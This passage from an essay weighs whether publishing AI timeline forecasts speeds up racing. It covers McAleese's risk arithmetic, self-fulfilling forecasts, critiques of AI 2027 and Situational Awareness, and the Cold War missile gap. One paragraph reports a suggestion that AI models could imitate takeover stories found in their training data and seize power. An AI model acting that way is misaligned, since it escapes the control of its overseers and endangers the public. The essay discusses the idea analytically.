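If a forecast does speed up AI, the harm can be estimated from two guesses by McAleese (2022) in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. McAleese puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, and guesses that researchers would need about 50 years to bring this close to zero. If they make steady progress, each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. McAleese calls both figures very uncertain and hopes only to be within a factor of ten.

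If a year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, a month lowers it by about 0.08 points. If a forecast brings superintelligence forward by a month, publishing it reduces the overall risk as long as the preparation it prompts lowers the risk by more than that. If it brings superintelligence forward by six months, the preparation has to lower the risk by more than half a point.

Preparation might mean making better use of the time that remains. Let T be the number of years until superintelligence if nobody publishes the forecast, and h the number of years by which publishing shortens the wait. Let r be the amount by which safety work lowers the risk each year, and g the proportion by which the forecast increases that amount. Publishing breaks even when

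r(1 + g)(T − h) = rT, or g = h / (T − h).

McAleese's guess, r, cancels out, so it does not matter here whether a year of research is worth one point or a tenth of a point. What matters is how much time is left:

| Years left without the forecast | Extra safety progress needed if AI comes one month sooner | If AI comes six months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |
| 1 | 9% | 100% |

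If advanced AI is ten years away, a forecast that shortens that time by a month can make up for the loss by making safety work less than 1% more productive each year. If AI is one year away, the required gain is 9%, and new staff and money have less time to become useful. An early warning therefore has to achieve less to be worthwhile, but people are also less likely to believe it.

The lost month could be worth more than an average month. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems that more closely resemble it. If the last month were worth three times the average, the loss would rise to 0.25 points.

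The earlier arrival of superintelligence also has some benefits. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. McAleese, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% this century. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, avoiding a month of it would reduce the total by about 0.007 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction the lost research would have brought. Delay may also make computing power cheap enough for many more organisations to build superintelligence, including some that cannot afford a safety team.

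The most serious omission is the effect of competition on safety. The calculation assumes that a forecast takes away a month and leaves the remaining time at least as productive as before. But if three years remain and the forecast leads developers to do 10% less safety work over that time, the loss is 0.3 points, more than three times the loss from the missing month. A race could do far more damage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity between two rivals could add 20 points to the risk of disaster. If that figure applied to the real world, a forecast with a 1 in 240 chance of having this effect would do as much expected harm through it as through the lost month.

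A forecast might instead persuade governments to slow down. By McAleese's guess, a one-year pause in which alignment research continued would reduce risk by one point, so a 1 in 12 chance of causing such a pause would offset the lost month. To offset a race that added 20 points of risk, the forecast would have to be 20 times as likely to cause the pause as to cause the race.

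## The view that forecasts shape events whether or not they are accurate

People who make the information-hazard argument assume that a forecast is accurate and ask whether publishing it does more harm than good. Other critics think a forecast's accuracy matters much less than whether people believe it. People who believe a forecast act on it even if it is wrong, as Americans did when they feared Japan's Fifth Generation project.

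The harm done by a false forecast falls outside Bostrom's definition, and the remedies differ too. Someone worried about an information hazard may want to keep the forecast private, whereas someone worried about the effects of people believing it may prefer to dispute it in public or tell people how they could change the outcome. Forecasts that influence events are also harder to judge afterwards, since a prediction may come true partly because people believed it.

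### How publishing a probability can change it

People's reactions to a forecast can make its outcome more likely (a self-fulfilling forecast) or less likely (a self-defeating one). Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an interview with the AI researcher Saffron Huang, includes examples of both. Venture capitalists invest in a company because of the hype around it, and the money helps it win the market. In 2016, forecasts strongly favoured Hillary Clinton, and some of her supporters may have stayed at home because they thought she would win, though nobody can show that she lost because of this. Some forecasts have no effect, such as bets on the next pope, because the bettors could not influence the cardinals.

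Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that transformative AI will arrive within five years. People respond, and the true probability becomes f(p). The announced number is accurate only if f(p) = p. The figures below are invented, and the last column lists every value of p that meets this condition.

| How people respond | True probability after the announcement, f(p) | Accurate forecasts |
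|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 30% | 30% |
| Developers hurry more as p rises | 10% + 0.6p | 25% |
| Governments intervene more as p rises | 60% − 0.5p | 40% |
| Developers race if p is at least 50% | 10% if p is below 50%, otherwise 95% | 10% and 95% |
| Governments intervene if p is at least 50% | 70% if p is below 50%, otherwise 20% | None |

This example assumes that silence has the same effect as announcing a probability of zero. If developers hurry more as the announced probability rises, announcing 60% might raise the true probability from 10% to 46%. The forecast is then self-fulfilling but still too high. If governments intervene more as the announced probability rises, announcing 60% might lower the true probability from 60% to 30%, which makes the forecast self-defeating. A forecaster who kept correcting the announced probability until it matched the true one would end up at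 25% in the first case and 40% in the second.

If the true probability f(p) varies continuously with the published forecast p, at least one forecast is accurate. The true probability cannot be below 0% when p is 0%, or above 100% when p is 100%, so f(p) and p must be equal somewhere in that range. If people respond suddenly, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if governments intervene only when p reaches 50%, and intervening cuts the true probability from 70% to 20%, then every forecast below 50% is too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. Even when an accurate forecast exists, finding it requires some idea of how people will react, and nobody knows the shape of f for AI.

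An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad result. Suppose developers race if the announced probability, p, is at least 50%, and the event has a 10% chance of happening without a race and a 95% chance with one. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are then both accurate, and the forecaster's choice between them decides whether there is a race. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The expected penalty for an accurate forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and about 0.05 at 95%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would announce 95% and start the race, even if it was likely to end in disaster.

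When forecasts make governments more cautious, forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate instead. If governments intervene more as p rises, the accurate forecast is 40%, but an exaggerated forecast of 60% would cut the true probability to 30%. This works only while people trust the forecaster, and the probability would return to 60% if they stopped listening. Honest forecasters can lose trust too. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic reader of the scenario expected people to look back and think it was too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

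### Huang's case against trying to predict AI

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thinks the authors' credentials and the scenario's precise details give newcomers the impression that events are more or less inevitable. People who believe that have little reason to look for ways to change events. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

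Huang mainly objects that the story hides the decisions that drive it. AI spreads through the economy as if by itself, whereas real employers do not replace their staff as soon as research shows that a machine is good enough. When the story does show a decision, a committee of ten makes it, and a difference of two votes determines whether humanity goes extinct or flourishes. Huang finds this bleak. She also thinks the authors underrate coordination between countries and institutions, which is central to climate policy, and rely too much on technical work and on virtuous people winning power struggles.

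A widely shared story can also affect how people interpret later events. Huang's interviewer gives the example of officials who assume that another country wants to escalate a conflict. Whatever that country does then seems to confirm the assumption, and the officials respond in ways that escalate the conflict. A government that has accepted a story about an AI race could misread a rival's new data centre in the same way.

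A good record does not necessarily make a forecaster a safe guide. Huang's interviewer points out that forecasters can be right on average by making new errors that cancel out old ones, and that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right. Huang would rather have a good explanation of what drives AI progress than an accurate date, because an explanation shows people what they could change. She thinks forecasting is most useful for narrow, well-defined questions, such as who will win an election. For AI, she and the interviewer would prefer a set of branching stories that show readers which actions lead to which futures.

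These objections are stronger against a single detailed story than against forecasting in general. A forecast can draw attention to a choice by showing when someone will have to make it and what is likely to happen if nobody does. Explanations and forecasts also depend on each other, since an explanation of AI progress that predicted nothing would be hard to test. If forecasters stayed silent, many people would go on assuming that AI will change little, which can discourage action as much as a belief in certain doom. Huang's claim that prediction is counterproductive is about how readers behave, and one discouraged friend is very little evidence for it.

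By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her online that his team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events much. He said they planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence in private. Huang thought this made sense, but she believed he probably underrated his influence and asked why the team had not waited to publish everything together.

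### Whether the authors' intentions settle the matter

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had anticipated the charge. In *AI 2027* they describe their goal as "predictive accuracy". They note in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they are "emphatically" not doing this and hope the events they depict never happen. In a box just before the two endings, they warn readers not to treat even the slowdown ending as a roadmap. They prefer slowing down to racing, but do not endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

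The footnote is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of secretly wanting a race, but it doesn't address the effect on readers, who may act on a forecast in ways its authors would hate. The authors did want to influence readers. Lifland told Filan that scenarios are a good way to reach a wide audience and that a story feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. The authors hoped, in effect, for a self-defeating forecast, one that would alarm people enough to prevent what it described. This hope is hard to reconcile with trying to predict accurately, because the scenario will turn out wrong if the warning works. Presenting the scenario as a forecast of what will happen if nobody changes course would remove the conflict.

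Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that he worries AI companies will put the scenario in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. He said they might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that China or a less careful company would otherwise win. But he argued that the companies would find some other justification for what they already wanted to do, and that the benefit of making the public think about AI is far greater than the harm. He said that if a bus seems to be heading off a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate.

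The two defences seem to conflict, since the scenario is supposed to have little effect on companies but a large one on everyone else. They are consistent if the companies already believed most of it. Kokotajlo says many of their employees expect something like the scenario, so they may have learned little from it. The bus analogy is less convincing for governments, because there are several buses, and each driver may speed up on hearing that another is close to a prize.

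A remark by the American vice-president, JD Vance, shows how hard it is to control what readers take from such a warning. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause and could then dominate everyone through its AI. One critic concluded that the scenario had failed, since its most powerful known reader still thought of a pause mainly in terms of the race with China. Someone else replied that getting a vice-president to discuss a pause at all was a great success for any piece of writing, and that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. Both could be right, since the scenario may have made Vance take loss of control more seriously without making him less worried about China.

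A forecast might fulfil itself without persuading anyone. Sun raised the possibility that AI models could learn from stories about AI takeovers in their training data and imitate them. Kokotajlo replied that if a company's AI would seize power because of such stories, the company has built it so badly that something else would probably go wrong. He thinks companies should remove the stories from the training data but still not trust a system that needed this precaution.

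### When a forecast presents AI as a contest between nations

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and urged the United States to build it first. Gideon Futerman, a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, argues that Aschenbrenner helps to create the dangerous world he claims only to describe.

The argument relies on securitisation theory, an approach in international relations. The theory holds that a danger becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valuable and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that people would not normally accept. The number of deaths does not decide which dangers get this treatment. If pollution from a power station killed ten people a year in a neighbouring country, hardly anyone would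 expect that country to bomb the station, but if a missile killed five, many people would consider it reasonable to bomb the launch site.

It also matters whose survival people think is at stake. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that the great powers failed to act adequately when they did not agree that all of humanity was in danger, and that they repeatedly put protecting the nation ahead of protecting everyone. After the Second World War, for example, governments considered putting atomic energy under international control, but their fear of losing an arms race outweighed their interest in the plan. They did better with the ozone hole, and partly succeeded with biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

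Futerman finds the national version throughout *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's threat to humanity. Futerman expects this framing to rule out a pause or a shared international project, and to shift decisions to a security establishment where safety researchers would have little say. Aschenbrenner hopes that America could use a large lead to make AI safe, but Futerman doubts that officials would slow down once they saw supremacy as a matter of survival. During the Cold War, American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed.

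Aschenbrenner expects AGI to require an enormously expensive government project. Futerman argues that if this is correct, AGI may be much further away unless the government treats it as a national emergency, and that Aschenbrenner is calling for the response that would make his predicted date come true. This argument looks less persuasive now than in 2024, because the forecasters who expect automated AI research in 2027 think private companies can achieve it without such a project.

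Readers disagreed about how much Futerman's essay proved. One accepted many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts but thought he was trying to make a story about the future come true by spreading it. Another replied that claims about a coming race are empirical, and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. This is a fair defence of honest forecasting, but it does not answer Futerman, who could accept that a race is likely and still think Aschenbrenner made it more likely.

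Another reader objected to how Futerman used Sears. By Sears's definition, an attempt to treat something as a threat to humanity fails only if states do too little about the danger. It is therefore true by definition that such failures leave the world in danger, and this doesn't show what causes them. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and that the definition was slippery. He is left with the causal claim that framing a danger as a matter of national security leads states to do too little about it. Ten historical cases can support that claim but not establish it, because governments whose interests already conflict may be more likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate.

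Some readers doubted that there was a better option. One agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but still thought his strategy was probably the best available. Another thought that national security officials might persuade a Republican administration to act when nobody else could. Futerman replied that Republicans care about other things as well, and that pessimism about cooperation is no reason to choose a strategy with a poor record. The disagreement is partly technical, because Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could solve alignment within months if they had a big enough lead, which makes racing for that lead look much safer.

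If Futerman is right, a forecast's framing does more harm than its date. A forecaster could publish the same probabilities but describe AI as a danger that China and the United States share. Readers might still think of the race for themselves, as Vance did, but the forecaster would not have told them that winning was the way to survive.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of short timelines object that people are acting on dates that are probably wrong. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner by warning that leaders could justify almost anything if they thought a contest for national survival would be over within a few years. During the Cold War, anti-communist "red scares" had ruined lives. The domino theory, which held that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, had helped lead the United States into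 the Vietnam War and into supporting coups in Latin America.

In Kannegieter's view, a government that expected AGI in three years might nationalise laboratories, restrict foreign researchers or ban some large models. These measures could stifle the innovation and collaboration needed to make AI safe. With ten more years, researchers could make progress on alignment and governments could build trust, so desperate measures would be unnecessary. Confidence that bigger models will solve everything could also distract from the weaknesses that researchers most need to fix.

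Progress since 2024 has made much of the technical evidence for this position out of date. Kannegieter wrote that language models cannot reason, pointing out that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of its answers right in arithmetic with numbers of five digits or more, and that the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where humans averaged 84%. Models now solve open problems in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kannegieter also expected that models would be unable to do AI research independently because they make things up. They still make things up, but they speed up AI research anyway, as METR found at Anthropic.

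A forecast of AGI by 2027 could still turn out to be too early. But the policy argument, that exaggerated dates lead to needlessly drastic measures, gets weaker as early dates become more plausible. Kannegieter allowed that some of these measures might be necessary if AGI were imminent. The Cold War examples apply either way, since leaders can overreact to a real danger. If they overreacted to an accurate forecast, Bostrom's definition would cover the harm after all.

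Other sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that society will change at the same speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal", and argued against seeing it as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities will.

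Kapoor and colleagues call the opposite view technological determinism. They attribute it to AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want only to protect them. In medicine, a determinist may expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a defender of the status quo may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but want to ask what would make them faster, such as whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

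They take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that the usual tests measure it well. Like other critics of benchmarks, they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet replace a research team, but it is weaker evidence against fast progress, because AI can speed up human researchers by doing the easily checked parts of their work.

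If these sceptics are right, an accurate forecast can still produce false beliefs. A minister who hears that a company will probably automate AI research in 2027 may assume that most office workers will lose their jobs in 2028, although the forecast does not cover how quickly employers will change. The minister might then focus on the laboratories and neglect the hospitals, courts and schools that will have to adapt. Forecasts also have more power over events on the sceptics' view than under determinism, because if human decisions set the pace, people's expectations of AI will affect how soon it changes their lives.

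## Evidence on whether forecasts speed up investment and racing

Premise 3 is a causal claim, so testing it against a case requires knowing what the forecast said, who acted on it, and whether they would have done the same without it. A forecast that came before a race may not have caused it, because the government may have been about to act anyway or may have reacted to the same event as the forecaster. The records that could settle this usually stay secret for decades, so the best-documented case is an old one.

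### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards launched the first two artificial satellites. In December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States expected to have far fewer by then, and many Americans feared a surprise attack could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

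The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, compare the forecast of February 1960 with what analysts later established:

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers in fact | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
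| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was made less than a year and a half in advance, yet it was too high by a factor of at least 35. It was also overconfident. *National Intelligence Estimate*, the State Department's published text of the forecast, records that every agency thought more than 200 launchers unlikely.

The forecasters were right that the Soviet Union could build a working ICBM but wrong that it would deploy the first model in large numbers. That missile worked well, but it was huge, and its fuel could not stay in it for long. Some time in 1958 Soviet leaders apparently chose to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed that mass deployment would follow. They had no photographs of launch sites outside the test range, but spy planes had covered only part of the country, so they did not treat the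 lack of photographs as evidence that no such sites existed.

Beliefs about Soviet intentions also shaped the forecasts. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion among historians and a former CIA officer, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled an earlier "bomber gap". In 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviets to have 500 bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, others concluded that the Soviets must be putting their effort into missiles instead, and reused the figure of 500 for missiles. People who were already sure that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first used the forecast to express that belief, so the forecast can't have been the original cause of their fear.

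The forecasts were secret, but the Air Force leaked its own higher figures, and politicians simplified them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that the public debate compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not start giving Congress estimates of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. The Air Force stood to get a bigger budget if people believed the high figures, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, were trying to win an election. The Soviet Union never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during these years.

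The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. According to the historian John Prados, a Soviet spy in the American military had access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could find out whether the bluff was working.

Secrecy therefore did not keep the forecast from the American public or the rival, and mainly made it harder to correct. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he could not say so convincingly without revealing that the plane existed. This is some evidence against publishing a forecast while withholding the measurements behind it.

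### What the United States built in response

The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) concludes that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it. The papers, which a CIA official prepared in 1968, put more weight on the Soviet tests and satellites, which alarmed forecasters, politicians and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it, since the missile test and the satellites came first. They would have frightened Americans even if nobody had made a projection.

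After becoming president in January 1961, Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to find out how big the gap was. McNamara recalled in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that this took three or four weeks and that the gap was in America's favour. He put the balance at about 6,000 American strategic warheads to 300 Soviet ones. Kaplan also thinks senior officials understood by about March that the United States was ahead.

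The build-up went ahead anyway. On 28 March, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), Kennedy proposed to raise the planned fleet of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to build them fast enough that all 29 would be at sea two months before the original 19 were due. He also asked to double the capacity for producing Minuteman, a land-based missile, calling the extra capacity insurance and admitting that the country might never need it. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missiles, according to McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967).

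Much of this would have happened without the missile gap. Eisenhower's government had started both programmes and had already planned the first 19 submarines. Kennedy also had a reason to want Polaris however many missiles the Soviets had, because an enemy could not easily find and destroy a submerged submarine. Belief in the gap might explain the speed of the build-up and some of its size, but not the decision to build missiles.

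McNamara's account of how he chose to build 1,000 missiles shows why correcting the forecast changed so little. An order for missiles took five to seven years to fill, so the right number depended on how many the Soviets would have by then. He estimated what they could produce and planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". One general wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the head of the Air Force wanted 3,000. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 would be enough, and McNamara suspected Kaysen had planned for the most probable case instead. If so, planning for the worse case accounted for about 600 of the 1,000 missiles.

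The false belief about 1961 was no longer held, but a forecast still drove the purchase. A government planning AI data centres would similarly need to guess how strong its rival will be when the centres open, so proof that the rival is behind today would only partly reassure it.

Domestic politics also mattered. McNamara remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more. The historian Tim Naftali told the same panel that Kennedy asked why the country needed so many missiles when the Soviets had so few. According to Naftali, the answer was that nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviets began a big programme and pulled ahead four years later. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, though others believe the Soviets would have built as many anyway.

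The declassified records don't support the claim, made in some retellings, that American leaders knew from the start that the estimates were wrong. The CIA discovered its error only in 1961. That September, the Air Force's intelligence chief still thought that the Soviets had probably had about 50 launchers in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). McNamara believed that the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith.

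Publishing the true figures may also have been dangerous. In 1961 the deputy defence secretary announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, whose bluff had been exposed, tried to deter the Americans by pressuring them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. If this one historian's interpretation is right, the accurate announcement did more harm than the false forecast had. Naftali found it odd that nobody suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him.

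The missile gap is good evidence that an alarming forecast can help to enlarge an arms programme, and that the programme can continue after the forecast is dropped. It is weaker evidence that a forecast can start a race, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already enemies and both knew that ICBMs were possible. The estimates were also of how many missiles a rival would have, whereas an AI timeline may not indicate who is ahead. The closest modern parallel is therefore a forecast of a specific rival's progress in AI.

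### "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was such a forecast. He predicted AGI by 2027, superintelligence by the end of the decade, and an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Around the same time, he founded an investment firm based on his view of AI, and by mid-2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. Like the Air Force, he stood to gain if people believed him, though the firm also shows that he was willing to bet on his forecast.

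On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes its further recommendation of long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

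Many people in AI safety suspected that Aschenbrenner's writing had influenced the commission. In one online discussion, a participant was distraught that the effective altruism movement had contributed to an arms race. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner's influence was likely, but did not blame the whole movement for what he had chosen to write. A third thought the movement deserved a good part of the credit or blame, since Aschenbrenner had learned its ideas and had mentors within it. Someone else pointed out that the background work began before he was involved.

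A sharper critic thought the outcome had been predictable for years. If people keep saying that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful, some listeners will ignore the warnings and try to build it first. A defender replied that AGI probably will be powerful, and that keeping quiet would not have helped because this becomes obvious once it starts to happen. The defender added that much of the movement had kept quiet, and considered that a mistake. This defence is strongest for the long run, but it does not address the possibility that a government could panic several years earlier than it otherwise would have.

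The timing and the similar proposals make it plausible that the essay influenced the commission, but the commission might have made the same proposal without it. Its job is to study competition with China, so it was already inclined to see a new technology as a contest. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal to Reuters by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date. A journalist who covered the report thought its evidence for a race was thin, which suggests that the commissioners did not reach their view by weighing forecasts carefully.

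The rivalry also predated the essay. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Another participant in the discussion called such controls a declaration of hostility, and argued that supporting them makes little sense unless one thinks a race is coming sooner or later. By this reasoning, a forecast could have contributed to the race through the export controls, well before Aschenbrenner wrote. But governments also restrict exports of military technology that nobody expects to transform the world. At most, the evidence suggests that *Situational Awareness* may have made the commission more ambitious and specific. The commission's recommendation was also only advice and did not commit any money to a race.

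Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI, try to steal American secrets and make an enormous effort of its own. In a 2026 online discussion of his record, one reader saw no sign of an arms race and said Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and were still years behind in making chips. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive, partly through real innovations, but that China was spending very little compared with the United States. The Chinese government was also discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best hardware it could get, to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. This suggests it did not believe that the winner of a race in the next two or three years would dominate the world.

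Some evidence pointed the other way, including smuggled chips and an American conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets. Both governments also described AI as a strategic contest. But states spy on each other's technology and buy what they can on the black market even when they don't believe AGI is near. If the more sceptical readers are right, the American debate about China resembled the Cold War missile gap, when the United States was ahead but hurried because it overestimated the Soviet effort.

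### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The most serious charge against early writing about powerful AI is that it helped create the companies now racing to build it. Some of their founders have said what influenced them.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001, he came to expect AGI within a few decades. Kurzweil forecast that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and Legg concluded that it would eventually be worth building a company around the result. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky was already one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence.

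OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky may have done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This testimony is striking, but Altman may have enjoyed the irony of giving such credit to one of his harshest critics.

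An email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is better evidence, because Altman wrote it at the time. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether his start-up programme, Y Combinator, should start a Manhattan Project for AI. The two men founded OpenAI with several others that December.

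This is very close to the mechanism in premise 3, in which someone becomes convinced that powerful AI is coming, distrusts the organisation most likely to build it, and enters the race. But the email contains no date. Altman's argument depended on AI being inevitable and on Google being in front, and it would have been almost as strong if AGI had been 30 years away. The early writers may have done more harm by persuading able people that AGI was possible and enormously important, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, than by forecasting when it would arrive.

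It is also unclear how much later the companies would have appeared without them. Legg was already interested in machine intelligence, and in 2012 a university group's image-recognition program showed how well large neural networks could work. Google and other companies soon competed to hire researchers who understood these methods. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, somebody would probably have built large language models within some years, perhaps without describing the goal as AGI. The founders' statements are therefore good evidence that writing about powerful AI affected who joined the race and how they thought about it, but weaker evidence about how much sooner the race began.

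### Whether forecasts move money

Investors could respond to a forecast of short timelines much faster than governments could. In an online discussion, one writer could not understand why people in AI safety would try to convince the public that timelines are short. The writer argued that investors who believed the forecast but not the warnings of danger would rush to put money into AI, which would shorten timelines further.

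One forecaster replied that he had worried about this before publishing a paper he co-wrote, but that it did not seem to have happened. He had noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In his experience, most people who sincerely believed that timelines were short were frightened. Enthusiastic investors usually meant that AI companies' revenues would multiply, not that a company might soon be able to impose a worldwide dictatorship. Venture capitalists who expected this revenue growth tended to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, since most venture capitalists could not afford a meaningful stake in a leading laboratory. He admitted that the people who contacted him might not be typical, and suspected that the largest investors thought they had better information than he could publish.

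His observation about Nvidia rules out only a large and sudden effect. If a company's shares often move by 3% in a day, nobody watching the price could pick out a 1% rise, even though that would be $30 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. An effect that built up over months, as investors read the paper and talked to one another, would be even harder to see. The money that matters most for a race may not pass through the stock market at all, for example when a private laboratory raises funds or a large company decides to build another data centre.

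Economists have found clearer effects from products. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied American companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first two weeks, daily share returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher at companies whose workers did more of the tasks that generative AI could help with or take over. Investors could try ChatGPT for themselves, and they responded within days.

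Even the release of new AI models did not necessarily persuade investors that AI would transform the economy. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. If a release had made investors expect explosive growth, long-term interest rates should have risen, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Instead, yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have lowered their growth expectations, or come to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Either way, there is little sign in these yields that investors were becoming convinced of short timelines.

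The clearest test so far of a written forecast's effect came on Sunday 22 February 2026, when the financial research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story written as if in June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who can no longer spend as they used to. Unemployment is above 10%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak, and the private credit market has collapsed (ForkLog, 2026). Citrini stated that this was a scenario, not a prediction.

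On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the scenario the main reason for the fall. According to another commentary on TheStreet Pro, the financial media spent most of the day blaming news about President Trump's tariffs, but fear of AI did more damage than the tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the week's fall may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

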